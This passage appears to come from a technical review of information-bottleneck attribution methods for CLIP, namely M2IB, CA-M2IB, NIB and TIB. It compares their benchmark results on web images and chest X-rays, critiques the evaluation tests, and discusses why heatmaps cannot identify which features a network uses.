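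This limitation goes beyond M2IB. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues explain in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) that CLIP computes a similarity by multiplying numbers from the image embedding by numbers from the text embedding, so every term in the result depends on both inputs. First-order methods, which score individual features, can assign the similarity either to the image or to the caption, but cannot show which parts interact. Moeller and colleagues instead score every pair of token and patch. These scores add up approximately to CLIP's similarity, provided that a black image and an empty text have a similarity close to zero with everything. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the same kind of pairwise scores to identify which parts of a text and an image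 match.

In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) class existing information-based explanations of CLIP as first-order methods, which score each image patch and text token separately. For a version of CLIP with 196 patches and a text of 30 tokens, they count 5,880 patch-token pairs, while a first-order method gives only 226 scores. They also prove that their pairwise scores can always be converted into first-order ones. The two imaginary models show that first-order scores cannot always be converted into pairwise ones.

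Users of M2IB can partly get around the problem by running it separately on "a dog" and "a bicycle". If only the animal is bright in the first map, that is evidence that CLIP matches the phrase "a dog" with the animal. But these maps explain the shorter texts, and CLIP may process "dog" differently within the longer caption.

### Tests on web images and chest X-rays

The main evidence for M2IB comes from a 2023 study that used ViT-B/32, a small, early version of CLIP. Wang and colleagues tested the model on 2,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images, and on 500 pairs from MS-CXR, which contains chest X-rays, short descriptions of findings and boxes around those findings. For the X-rays, they used CXR-RePaiR, a CLIP model fine-tuned on radiology data.

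They compared M2IB with five other methods. Grad-CAM and plain gradients use derivatives of the similarity. KernelSHAP and RISE are perturbation methods, which hide different parts of the input and record how the similarity changes. The fifth, by Chefer and co-authors, follows relevance through the attention layers of a transformer.

Two of the tests check whether the highlighted parts are enough for a match. For images, the tester multiplies every pixel by its score in the map, which darkens low-scoring areas. For text, the tester keeps only the highest-scoring half of the tokens. CLIP then recalculates the similarity. Confidence drop is the average fall in similarity, counting any rise as zero, so lower is better. Confidence increase is the percentage of pairs whose similarity rises, so higher is better. The two measures need to be read together because a map that is fully bright everywhere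 leaves the image unchanged, which gives a perfect confidence drop of 0 but also a confidence increase of 0.

The third test, ROAR+, modifies ROAR, which deletes the highest-scored parts and retrains the model. Wang and colleagues replaced the top quarter of the pixels with the average colour and the top half of the tokens with padding, then fine-tuned CLIP on the damaged pairs. The ROAR+ score is the relative rise in loss on intact validation pairs, compared with fine-tuning on undamaged data. A higher score is better because it suggests the deleted parts contained what the model needed to learn.

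In each cell, M2IB's result comes first, followed by the best result among the other five methods:

| Data | Confidence drop (%) | Confidence increase (%) | ROAR+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web images | 1.11; RISE 1.12 | 41.55; Chefer 37.41 | 10.59; Chefer 7.66 |
| Web captions | 1.06; Chefer 1.06 | 38.55; KernelSHAP 46.87 | 60.41; Chefer 53.57 |
| X-ray images | 0.55; gradients 0.81 | 45.92; gradients 35.08 | 38.70; gradients 25.46 |
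| X-ray texts | 2.28; RISE 1.16 | 35.48; RISE 57.20 | 16.31; gradients 15.79 |

M2IB did best on images in all three tests, though its lead over RISE in confidence drop on web images is too small to matter. The lead on X-rays is much larger.

The text results are mixed. RISE won both confidence tests on the X-ray descriptions by a wide margin, and KernelSHAP had the highest confidence increase on web captions. Wang and colleagues explain that perturbation methods do well on short texts because they can try every possible mask and find the best one. Trying every mask is practical only for very short texts. RISE used 256 masks, which is the number of ways to keep or hide 8 tokens, but 20 tokens allow more than a million. The explanation also doesn't account for KernelSHAP doing slightly worse than M2IB on the X-ray descriptions. Perturbation methods have a more general advantage because they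 measure how the similarity changes when tokens are hidden, as the confidence tests do.

Wang and colleagues name only perturbation methods as exceptions to M2IB's lead, but two gradient methods also narrowly beat it on text. Plain gradients did so on confidence increase for web captions (38.96%), and Grad-CAM did so in both confidence tests on the X-ray descriptions.

M2IB's results on captions may also be less reproducible than those on images. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reran M2IB on Conceptual Captions in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, which introduced NIB. The confidence drop for images was 1.12, almost the same as before, but for captions it was 1.71 instead of 1.06.

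M2IB scored best on ROAR+ for all four kinds of data, although on X-ray descriptions its lead over plain gradients was within the margin of error. Unlike ROAR, ROAR+ leaves the validation data intact, which Wang and colleagues chose so that all methods would face the same data. The model therefore learns from damaged pairs and is tested on undamaged ones, and some of the rise in loss may come from this mismatch.

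They also chose M2IB's settings by ROAR+ score, trying 27 combinations of layer, β and noise variance on separate samples of 500 pairs from each dataset. On X-ray images, even the worst combination scored 25.2, about the same as the best competing method in the main test, so the result there does not depend much on tuning. On web images, 9 combinations scored below the 7.66 of Chefer's method. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but M2IB's lead on web images seems to depend on well-chosen settings.

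M2IB was much faster than RISE, taking 1.2 seconds and 100 runs of the model for one image-text pair on an RTX 8000 graphics card. RISE took 7.8 seconds and about 2,300 runs, with 2,048 masks for the image and 256 for the text.

### A low overlap with the doctors' boxes

Wang and colleagues also measured the overlap (IoU) between the map and the boxes on MS-CXR, keeping only the areas with scores above a 75% threshold and combining all the boxes for a finding. M2IB scored 22.59%, compared with 21.65% for Chefer and colleagues' method, 21.6% for plain gradients and 10.97% for RISE. M2IB's lead over the next-best method is larger than the variation between runs, but it is less than one percentage point, which makes little practical difference.

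Wang and colleagues give two possible reasons for the low score. First, M2IB highlights irregular shapes, as a segmentation would, while the boxes are rectangles, so a map that followed the outline of a finding exactly would leave the corners of the box empty. Second, CXR-RePaiR was not trained to locate findings and may have learned only a rough relationship between X-rays and text. In that case, even a perfect map of the model's evidence would overlap poorly with the boxes.

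Both explanations are reasonable, but the test can't show how much either contributes. The first also applies to the competing methods. The second leaves open whether the model or the attribution method is at fault.

The threshold may be a third cause. In ROAR+, Wang and colleagues use 75% as a percentile, which selects the top quarter of the pixels. If 75% means the same here, the selected area always covers a quarter of the image. For a finding whose box covers 10% of the image, the IoU could then be at most 0.10/0.25, or 40%, even if the selected area included the whole box. A random quarter of the pixels would get about 8%.

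### Changing the weights

Wang and colleagues also ran the weight randomisation check, comparing maps from CLIP fine-tuned on chest X-rays, the original CLIP, and models with more and more layers randomised, starting with the last. The maps and token scores changed with the weights, so M2IB passes this minimum requirement. The maps were also more accurate for the fine-tuned model than for the original, as they should be if they reflect what the model has learned about X-rays.

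Randomising layer 9, where the bottleneck was, and the layers before it seemed to have a larger effect than randomising only the later layers. The formulas suggest this is because the later layers influence the map only through the similarity, while the earlier ones also produce the feature values f in the penalty. A map could keep some of its structure from f even when the layers that compare the image with the caption are random. Schulz and colleagues measured the change in IBA's maps with a similarity index, but the evidence for M2IB consists of example maps, so it does not show how much structure survives.

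### Partial objects and sensitive settings

M2IB sometimes highlights only part of an object. Wang and colleagues show this for web images whose captions mention a sea and a bridge. They suggest that CLIP probably relies on only a few patterns in the image, in which case a map that leaves out the rest would be accurate.

The penalty can cause the same result even if CLIP uses the whole object. In the earlier example, the best mask for "a dog beside a bicycle" kept both objects when each added 0.2 to the penalty. At 0.35 each, keeping both gives 0.30 and keeping either one gives 0.36, so the search would drop one, although the encoder responds to both. Different parts of a bridge could compete in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that a smaller β enlarges the highlighted area, but this would happen under either explanation. A more informative test would be to hide the highlighted part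 of the bridge and measure the similarity again. If CLIP still matched the image with the caption almost as well, the rest of the bridge must contain usable evidence.

M2IB sometimes keeps repeated evidence. In another of the paper's examples, it highlighted every occurrence of an object that appeared several times. Cosine similarity can keep rising as more matching features get through, so keeping several copies improves the objective as long as the gain in similarity exceeds the penalty.

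The second limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge is that different combinations of layer, β and noise variance produce different maps. The image maps are usually less stable than the text scores. If the bottleneck comes too early, useful features have not yet formed, and if it comes too late, it has little effect. The effect of β also depends on the layer. With a noise variance of 1 on web images, reducing β from 1 to 0.1 raised the ROAR+ score from 7.75 to 12.72 at layer 9, but lowered it from 12.08 to 10.33 at layer 8.

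ROAR+ can help choose the settings, but it depends only on which pixels and tokens score highest, not on differences among the rest. Wang and colleagues note that a setting with a slightly lower ROAR+ score can produce a more attractive map. They recommend considering several measures, example maps and the purpose of the explanation. Choosing by appearance is risky, however, because someone who expects CLIP to use the whole bridge may reduce β until the whole bridge is highlighted.

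## Random, unstable and forced maps: the successors of M2IB

M2IB searches for the image mask and the text mask separately, so it never connects a word with an image region. Its maps also depend on random noise and on β, and it produces a map even when the caption is wrong. CA-M2IB, NIB and TIB are each meant to fix one of these faults. The main tests of all three used ViT-B/32, the small, early CLIP model that Wang and colleagues had used, so these tests show little about larger models.

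### Letting the image and the caption interact

Bourigault, Bourigault and Mandic (2024), in *Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution with Cross-Attention Guidance*, added cross-attention to M2IB and called the result CA-M2IB. Cross-attention is an operation that lets one input select information from another. M2IB compares the noisy image features Z with a fixed embedding E of the caption. CA-M2IB replaces E with a target that depends on Z:

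Ẽ = softmax( Q(Z) K(E)ᵀ / √d ) V(E)

Q, K and V are learned transformations, and d is a scaling factor that keeps the products from becoming too large. The softmax turns the products into weights that add up to 1, and Ẽ is the weighted average of the vectors in V(E). For example, with the caption "a dog beside a bicycle", dog-like image features could give most of the weight to the word "dog" and move the target towards it. This requires E to contain several vectors, such as one per token. If E were the single vector that CLIP outputs for a whole caption, its weight would be 1 whatever the image contained.

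The optimiser then adjusts the mask and the attention parameters together to make the noisy image embedding similar to Ẽ at a low penalty. The text search works in the same way with the roles reversed. In each cell of the table, M2IB's result comes first and CA-M2IB's second:

| Data | Confidence drop (%), lower is better | Confidence increase (%), higher is better | ROAR+ (%), higher is better |
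|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray images | 0.52; 0.46 | 46.56; 48.93 | 39.47; 43.25 |
| X-ray texts | 2.25; 2.02 | 36.09; 39.89 | 16.72; 18.51 |
| Web images | 1.08; 1.01 | 42.22; 46.35 | 10.82; 12.37 |
| Web captions | 1.03; 0.94 | 39.30; 42.46 | 61.53; 64.60 |

Overlap with the doctors' boxes on the X-rays also rose, from 23.04% to 25.21%. CA-M2IB beat M2IB in all 13 comparisons, although some leads were small. On web images, for example, the ROAR+ averages differ by 1.55 points, with standard errors of about 0.9 each. RISE did much better than both methods in the confidence tests on X-ray texts.

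Bourigault and colleagues report that CA-M2IB seems to help mainly with specialised vocabulary. For common words, they found that results became slightly better or slightly worse, and they suggest M2IB may be the better choice. This is hard to reconcile with their table, where CA-M2IB also won all six comparisons on ordinary web images and captions.

It is also unclear why the scores improved. In M2IB, the search can raise the similarity only by letting through features that match the caption, while in CA-M2IB it can also move the target towards whatever features get through. CLIP has no attention between its encoders, so CA-M2IB's maps describe CLIP with an extra trained part, which adds 2% to its parameters. The confidence tests and ROAR+ use CLIP without that part, so the gains there are some evidence that the maps fit the original model. But the table compares only complete methods. Shuffling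 the captions in CA-M2IB's attention step would show how much of the gain comes from matching words with image features.

CA-M2IB outputs only one score per patch and one per token, so its maps don't show links between words and regions, even if the attention uses those links.

### Turning all the features up together

Zhu and colleagues set out to remove M2IB's randomness and β. They also object that its scores cannot be negative and that a score measures how much information passes through a location rather than how much the location contributes to the match.

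They don't measure how much M2IB's maps vary between runs. Wang and colleagues report tiny standard errors over ten seeds, but these are for averages over hundreds or thousands of pairs, which could stay the same even if individual maps changed a good deal. The effect of β is much better documented. When Zhu and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.9 on web images, M2IB's confidence drop grew from 0.87 to 2.97 and its confidence increase fell from 38.65% to 23.25%.

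Their method, NIB, applies a single number λ to all the features z at the chosen layer:

z̃ = λz + ε

where ε is normal noise with mean 0 and variance σ². They then let σ² go to zero, so only λz remains. There is no mask to search for and nothing random. NIB raises λ from 0 to 1 and divides the resulting change in similarity among the features. If S is the cosine similarity between the image and the caption, the score of position i is

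A_i = Σ_c ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂z̃_ic) (∂z̃_ic/∂λ) dλ

The sum runs over the channels c. The first factor is the effect of a small change in the feature on the similarity, and the second is the speed at which the feature grows. Since z̃ = λz, the second factor is just z_ic, which can move outside the integral:

A_i = Σ_c z_ic ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂z̃_ic) dλ, with the derivative taken at λz

Integrated Gradients scores an input x against a baseline b with

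(x_i − b_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i dt, with the derivative taken at b + t(x − b)

Setting x = z, b = 0 and F = S in the Integrated Gradients formula gives NIB's formula before the sum over channels, so NIB is Integrated Gradients applied to a hidden layer with a baseline of zero. Zhu and colleagues present it as a new bottleneck theory, although they say it should satisfy two of the axioms introduced with Integrated Gradients.

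The scores add up to the similarity with all features present minus the similarity with all features at zero. Suppose a photograph contains a dog and a bicycle, each with a feature value of 2, and the later layers output the embedding (dog, bicycle, 1), scaled to length 1. The last entry, before scaling, is 1 for every image. If the caption "a dog" has the embedding (1, 0, 0), its similarity to the photograph is 2/3, or 0.67. With both features at zero, the similarity is 0.

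| Feature | NIB score | Actual loss of similarity when only this feature is set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| bicycle | −0.29 | −0.23 |
| sum | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The negative score correctly indicates that the bicycle weakens the match with "a dog", which an M2IB map cannot show. But the scores do not measure the effect of removing one object. Removing the dog would lower the similarity by 0.67, not 0.96.

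NIB also lacks the bottleneck's guarantee because it never removes some features while keeping others. A zero score can mean that a feature had no effect, or that its positive and negative effects along the path cancelled out. However, NIB always gives equal scores to two identical dogs that affect the similarity in the same way, while a bottleneck search may keep one and drop the other.

### Why NIB's scores are not bits

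With noise present, Zhu and colleagues show that the information getting through is at most the average of ½λ²‖z‖²/σ² nats, where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared features. The bound grows with λ, so raising λ does seem to open a bottleneck. The trouble starts when the noise disappears. For ‖z‖² = 1, the bound becomes:

| Noise variance σ² | Bound at λ = 0.5 | Bound at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 nats | 0.5 nats |
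| 0.01 | 12.5 nats | 50 nats |
| 0.0001 | 1,250 nats | 5,000 nats |

Both columns grow without bound as σ² goes to zero, so there are no finite limits to compare. According to the appendix, the ordering still holds, but the proof makes the difference vanish by letting the two values of λ approach each other. That is a different limit, so the proof does not establish the claim.

Halving every feature without adding noise removes no information, because doubling the results restores the originals. NIB shrinks the features along its path, but they carry as much information at λ = 0.01 as at λ = 1, and lose all of it at once when λ reaches 0. Its scores are usable, but they are shares of a change in cosine similarity rather than amounts of information in bits.

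### What NIB gains and what it still leaves open

Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods on Conceptual Captions, ImageNet and Flickr8k, a collection of about 8,000 photographs with descriptions. M2IB's result comes first and NIB's second:

| Data | Image confidence drop | Image confidence increase (%) | Text confidence drop | Text confidence increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 1.12; 0.94 | 39.3; 42.5 | 1.71; 0.27 | 37.4; 44.0 |
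| ImageNet | 1.16; 0.90 | 49.4; 53.1 | 2.60; 0.42 | 25.4; 56.1 |
| Flickr8k | 1.47; 1.45 | 28.1; 28.1 | 2.08; 0.46 | 34.7; 55.3 |

NIB was also 2.4 to 3.1 times as fast. Its gains over M2IB look enormous on text, but on images they are modest and depend on M2IB's β. The comparison used β = 0.1, but the appendix shows that at β = 0.01, M2IB had a lower image confidence drop than NIB on all three datasets. A small β can lower the drop simply by making more of the map bright, but that doesn't fully explain the results, because on Flickr8k M2IB with β = 0.05 beat NIB on both drop (1.33) and increase (29.0%). On text, M2IB's confidence drop stayed well above NIB's at every β. NIB's main benefit on images is therefore that users don't have to tune β.

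These methods still require the user to choose a layer, and the best layer differs between images and text. On ImageNet, moving from layer 9 to layer 3 improved the image confidence drop from 0.90 to 0.69 but worsened the text confidence drop from 0.42 to 2.37.

The number of steps also matters, because NIB approximates the integral by a sum, normally with ten terms. More steps should bring the scores closer to their theoretical values. But going from 5 to 20 steps more than doubled the text confidence drop, where lower is better, from 0.38 to 0.83 on Flickr8k and from 0.21 to 0.47 on Conceptual Captions. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless describe the change on Conceptual Captions as a slight improvement. If a rough approximation does better than an accurate one, either the test measures something slightly different from the integral or something in the rough version happens to help.

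Only examples support the negative scores. In one photograph of a dog and a cat, M2IB highlighted the cat's face when the caption was about the dog, and NIB did not. A direct test would hide the regions with negative scores and check whether the similarity rises. The confidence increase is close to such a test, since darkening a harmful region should improve the match, but it does not separate negative scores from scores near zero.

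More generally, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution methods with two common properties, completeness and linearity, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the output, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate scores. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and the result holds for moderately rich classes of models, which neural networks easily satisfy.

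In a model with a single feature, completeness fixes the feature's score at S(1) − S(0), where S(1) is the similarity at the feature's present value. If the score is 0.67, the similarity at that value could be rising, flat or falling, depending on the curve between the two points. The score therefore doesn't show whether slightly more of the feature would improve the match.

NIB's scores have both properties. Linearity here concerns how the scores depend on the function being explained, so it holds even though cosine similarity is not a linear function of the features. The result should therefore apply to NIB as an explanation of the layers after the bottleneck. Conclusions about pixels are more uncertain because they also depend on how the earlier layers mixed the image. The theorem shows that such methods can fail, but not that they fail for CLIP or on every question. Bilodeau and colleagues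 recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can work better than a complex attribution method. In the example with the dog and the bicycle, that would mean removing the bicycle and measuring the similarity again.

M2IB falls outside the theorem because its scores are neither complete nor linear, but this does not make it more reliable.

### A wrong caption still gets a map

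CA-M2IB and NIB both assume that the caption fits the image. When it doesn't, Huang and colleagues call the resulting map a "forced explanation". Suppose a photograph of a dog is paired with the caption "a bicycle". The penalty alone would close M2IB's mask everywhere, but the search opens it wherever the gain in similarity outweighs the penalty. If a wire fence in the photograph looks slightly like spokes, the mask may open there, and rescaling the finished map then makes the fence fully bright, as it would a real bicycle.

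Wrong captions are common in data from the web. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than half of the clips in a large video collection did not match their text. They treat such a dataset as a mixture of pairs that match and pairs that don't, with a hidden variable S for the type of pair. If φ is the share of matching pairs, the fit term splits into three parts:

I(Z;Y) = φ I_A(Z;Y) + (1 − φ) I_M(Z;Y) + I(Z;Y;S)

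I_A and I_M are the average amounts of information that the noisy features carry about the text within matching and mismatched pairs, respectively. The last part is the total information minus the information within the groups, and it can be positive or negative. Suppose 80% of pairs match, and the features carry 2 bits about the caption in matching pairs and 0.5 bits in mismatched ones. The first two parts are then 1.6 and 0.1 bits. The information in mismatched pairs could come from a travel site that mixes up its captions but uses words like "beach" for all its photographs. The 0.1 bits count towards the total, so a search that maximises the total may keep them even though they come from wrong captions.

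The equation is correct, but it describes a representation learned from many pairs. M2IB fits a new mask for each pair, so wrong captions elsewhere in the dataset cannot affect that mask. The forced map arises instead because M2IB maximises similarity to whatever caption it receives.

The proposed repair, TIB, does address this cause by weakening the fit for unreliable pairs. M2IB's derivation assumes a variance of 1 when it compares the two embeddings. TIB estimates a separate variance σ² for each pair and minimises

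(d/2) ln σ² + ‖e − g‖² / (2σ²) + β KL

where e is the caption's embedding, g is the embedding of the noisy image and d is the number of entries in each. A large σ² weakens the pull towards the caption, while the first term prevents σ² from growing without limit. For a fixed mask, the best variance is ‖e − g‖²/d, which equals (2 − 2 cos)/d for embeddings of length 1. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 would therefore have a variance of 0.4/d, and a pair with 0.2 would have 1.6/d. The second caption's pull on the mask would be a quarter as strong. If the two similarities were 0.3 and 0.2, the pulls would differ by only about an eighth, so the repair depends on how far apart CLIP puts right and wrong captions. Huang and colleagues also multiply the fit by a power of σ² to stabilise the optimisation, which softens the difference further.

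A small network predicts σ² from the image's features, and the caption affects this prediction only through the loss during fitting. σ² also sets how strong the mask's noise is, so features that the mask blocks in an unreliable image-caption pair receive stronger noise.

TIB uses only one variance per image-caption pair. If the caption is "a red car beside a tree" and the car is blue, TIB can reduce the influence of the whole caption, but it cannot reduce the influence of "red" without also reducing that of "car" and "tree".

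### The test with altered captions

To test TIB, Huang and colleagues used RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs with phrases that refer to particular objects and outlines of those objects. They made two altered versions of each caption. The selective version leaves out one to three elements, such as an object or an attribute, and the perturbed version replaces one element with another of the same kind or with a synonym. The table shows the average overlap (IoU, in %) between the maps and the objects:

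| Caption | M2IB | NIB | TIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 14.20 | 11.96 | 16.26 |
| selective | 11.76 | 9.72 | 14.21 |
| perturbed | 8.73 | 7.08 | 11.83 |

TIB scored highest each time, including against six other methods, and the perturbation reduced its score the least. Its overlap fell by 27%, compared with 39% for M2IB and 41% for NIB. The drops in all three support the claim that caption errors damage the maps.

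It is less certain that TIB won because it detects such errors. Its lead over M2IB was 2.06 points with the original captions and 3.10 with the perturbed ones, so about two thirds of the lead does not depend on the alterations.

The test also rewards the wrong behaviour in some cases. If the perturbation turns "dog" into "cat", a method that avoids forced explanations should highlight little or nothing, but it gets a higher overlap score if it highlights the dog. If only the colour is wrong, highlighting the object may be reasonable. If the replacement is a synonym, the caption contains no error. The overlap score also can't detect that a map has become weaker, because Huang and colleagues rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 and then keep everything above 0.5. A map with the same pattern at a tenth of the strength gets the same score. Their example maps show weaker highlighting for completely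 mismatched pairs, which is the effect TIB should have, but the overlap test can't confirm it.

Changing the variance provides better evidence that it carries some information about caption errors. Using a fixed variance raised the confidence drop by 0.47 for perturbed captions but only 0.12 for original ones. Reversing the learned variances, so that unreliable pairs received the strongest pull, raised it by 0.94 and 0.29, respectively. The confidence increase is less convincing, since a fixed variance lowered it by about 4 percentage points for both kinds of caption.

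A high variance could also mean that a caption is correct but difficult. To examine this, Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite captions more vaguely without making them false. For example, "a busy bus station" became a transit hub where travellers wait or move between buses. With more optimisation steps, the variance fell substantially for the vaguer captions but stayed high for the perturbed ones.

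This suggests using the variance to flag unreliable pairs. When Huang and colleagues discarded the 20% of pairs with the highest variance, the overlap on RefCOCO rose from 16.26 to 18.11 for TIB, from 14.20 to 15.05 for M2IB and from 11.96 to 12.92 for NIB. The variance also helps filter the maps of other methods, then, and not only those of TIB. CLIP's own similarity score might do the same without an extra network, but Huang and colleagues did not include it when they compared ways to rank pairs by reliability.

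The settings used to fit the mask make all these numbers harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues took ten steps with a learning rate of 0.01, whereas M2IB originally used a rate of 1. If every mask value started at 0.993, as in IBA, ten such steps could lower it only to about 0.9926, so the map would mostly show where the features are large. They report no significant difference with other learning rates, which is reassuring about the scores but odd if the maps depend on optimizing the mask.

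### Better confidence scores and worse overlap

The same experiments compare NIB with M2IB, and which one does better depends on the test. NIB did better in 8 of the 10 confidence comparisons, which used web images, Flickr8k and RefCOCO. On RefCOCO images, for example, its confidence drop was 0.72 and M2IB's was 0.84. But M2IB's maps overlapped better with the objects for all three kinds of caption. M2IB also did better in two of the three tests based on ROAR, and NIB in the other, with differences of up to 10 points.

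These results need not contradict each other. If CLIP recognises a surfer partly by the waves, a map that keeps the waves will do well in the confidence tests but overlap less with the surfer. NIB might therefore describe CLIP better but locate objects less accurately.

The threshold could produce the same pattern without any difference in what the methods find. Suppose a dog covers ten patches. After rescaling, one of them scores 1, the other nine score 0.45 and the background scores 0. Only one patch passes the threshold of 0.5, so the overlap is 10%. If the nine patches scored 0.55 instead, the overlap would be 100%, although both maps rank the patches in the same order. A method with a few extreme scores is at a disadvantage in this test, and the averages don't show whether NIB is such a method.

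Tests of the same type disagree on whether NIB improves on M2IB for text. Zhu and colleagues measured a text confidence drop of 0.27 for NIB and 1.71 for M2IB on Conceptual Captions. Huang and colleagues used the same CLIP model, layer, β and dataset, but measured 1.13 for NIB and 0.90 for M2IB, which reverses the order. The M2IB results from Wang and colleagues and from Bourigault and colleagues are also much closer to 0.90, so 1.71 is the outlier. The samples differ, and the rule for hiding tokens may differ too, since Huang and colleagues describe a cut-off at the top quarter instead of the top half. In a caption of about ten words, the top quarter leaves two or three words and the top half leaves five.

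## Why a map made from images alone cannot name what it highlights

M2IB and its successors all receive a caption, so the text influences every search. IBA and the other visual bottlenecks work without one, so anyone who sees a bright patch on their maps has to guess what the network detected there. A sharper map would still leave this uncertain, because mutual information does not depend on what features are called, the map adds up all the features at a location, and one location usually has several properties that a network could use.

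### Renaming leaves the information unchanged

Swapping the names of two labels, like swapping black and white in the two-pixel world, leaves mutual information unchanged, because names play no part in its formula:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The values x and y only tell us which probabilities belong together, so renaming them just reorders the sum.

The appendix of *Estimating Mutual Information* extends this to continuous variables and any smooth change that can be undone, such as replacing a positive number by its logarithm. The change multiplies the density of X by a factor J_X and that of Y by a factor J_Y. The joint density gains both factors, so they cancel:

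J_X J_Y p(x,y) / [ J_X p(x) · J_Y p(y) ] = p(x,y) / [ p(x) p(y) ]

IBA's fit term doesn't use names either, because the cross-entropy refers to a class by its number. ImageNet's class 928 is "ice cream". If someone renamed it "bicycle" in the list of class names, the search would produce the same map with a different title.

IBA's score depends on a feature's numerical values but not on what the feature stands for. Some reversible changes to those values alter the score, because IBA adds noise directly to the layer's output. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all its values are cubed. This loses no information, since taking the cube root restores the originals. But at λ = 0.5, the score for a feature value of 3 rises from 2.08 to 9.22 bits, because its cube, 27, lies about seven standard deviations from the mean of the cubed values.

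Tishby and colleagues rejected the common view that information theory is almost irrelevant to meaning, but they defined relevance as information about a second variable. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) attributes their choice of mutual information to an intuition that it offers a natural approach to meaning and relevance, and notes that a formal link to a coding problem came later. One of Tishby and colleagues' examples is the information that pictures of faces provide about people's names. A bottleneck with that target keeps whatever distinguishes Anna's face from Bruno's. If Anna and Bruno exchange names, the best compressed representation stays the same, and neither before nor after the exchange does it include the fact that the distinguishing feature is a nose.

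### Adding up the channels

Schulz and colleagues add up the scores of all 512 channels at each position, so the map would not show which features contributed even if every feature had a name. Suppose that at one position a texture channel scores 1.18 bits and an edge channel 0.46 bits, the values for an unusual and an average feature at λ = 0.5. The map shows 1.64 bits. If the two scores were swapped, it would show the same total, although the network would then depend more on the edge than on the texture.

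Keeping 512 separate maps instead of adding them together shows which channel carried the information, which can be useful for comparing two images, but it identifies each channel only by a number. The number itself means nothing, because reordering the channels, along with the weights that connect them to the next layer, gives a network with exactly the same outputs. To name a channel, someone has to look at images that activate it strongly, match those images with text, or alter an image and see how the channel responds. Murphy had to do this with the attention head that seemed to mark repeated patterns. This can succeed, but the name then comes from the examples and the person studying them. A channel may also respond to more than one kind of thing.

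Published descriptions of heatmaps often omit details of how the maps were computed. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of methods that adapt Grad-CAM to transformers, found papers that did not fully specify which internal numbers they had used. Some also did not explain whether they had averaged over image patches, attention heads or feature dimensions. The methods' results all look like heatmaps, but some show patch scores, others attention and others activations.

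### One location, several properties

A map can correctly highlight the region a network uses without showing which property of that region the network relies on. For example, two networks learn to distinguish "no entry" signs from "parking" signs. In the training images, every "no entry" sign is red and round, and every "parking" sign is blue and square. One network learns to use colour and the other learns to use shape, and both classify every training image correctly.

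At the sign's position, the features include a colour channel (1 for red, −1 for blue) and a shape channel (1 for round, −1 for square). The two signs are equally common, so each channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When IBA explains the colour network's prediction, the search blocks the shape channel, which then scores 0 bits. If it leaves the colour channel at λ = 0.9, that channel scores 3.19 bits. For the shape network, the two channels trade places. The table adds two signs that were not in the training images:

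| Sign | Colour network | Shape network | Map for either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| red and round | no entry | no entry | 3.19 bits at the sign |
| blue and square | parking | parking | 3.19 bits at the sign |
| red and square | no entry | parking | 3.19 bits at the sign |
| blue and round | parking | no entry | 3.19 bits at the sign |

The two networks have identical maps for all four signs but give different outputs for two of them. The maps cannot reveal this difference, but running both networks on a single photograph of a red square sign would. The argument therefore limits only what a map can show, and people can still learn more about a network by experiment.

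In a real photograph, the map could be highlighting many things besides colour and shape. A bright position on an IBA map can also reflect both an object and its background, because each feature in a middle layer depends on a much larger area of the image than its own block of pixels.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the same point with a photograph of a husky. The attention maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so the map offered as an explanation of the right answer would explain an absurd one equally well. Rudin criticises researchers for showing only the map for the correct class, which hides this problem. She accepts that such maps can show which parts of an image a classifier leaves out, and IBA's guarantee about dark areas is of this kind. She recommends replacing black-box models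 with ones that people can understand directly.

Rudin's example is a single image, and maps for different classes often differ. Separate maps would show that the network uses different places for "husky" and "flute", but each place has a colour, a texture and a shape, and the maps would not show which of these the network used.

### The label names the decision

Every class map comes with a word, but that word names the network's output, not the highlighted area. In the locomotive example from Schulz and colleagues, the map is titled "locomotive" while the bright area contains railway tracks, so a reader who applied the title to that area would be wrong. A user who requested a map for "flute" would get one with that title even if the photograph contained no flute.

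Without a label or a caption, a bottleneck's fit term has no target. If we remove that term, only the penalty remains, so the search replaces every feature with noise and the map goes black. Tishby and colleagues explain that finding a relevant summary is not a well-posed problem until someone defines relevance. The usual substitute for the label or caption is one of the model's own outputs.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, compare three such targets. Their method, SEAMS, searches for a small set of pixels that preserves a chosen output of a frozen network. It is not an information bottleneck, since it penalises the area of the mask instead of the information that passes, and it has no score in bits. But it makes a similar trade-off. With g(x) as the output to preserve, SEAMS minimises

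average of ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖² + 2α

where x̃ is the altered image and α is a budget that limits the average value of the mask. Pixels with a mask value of 1 stay as they are. Where the mask is 0, SEAMS substitutes a mixture of a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and a badly distorted one, with α as the share of the distorted copy. At each of 2,000 steps it also shifts, rotates and recolours the altered image slightly, so that the mask doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

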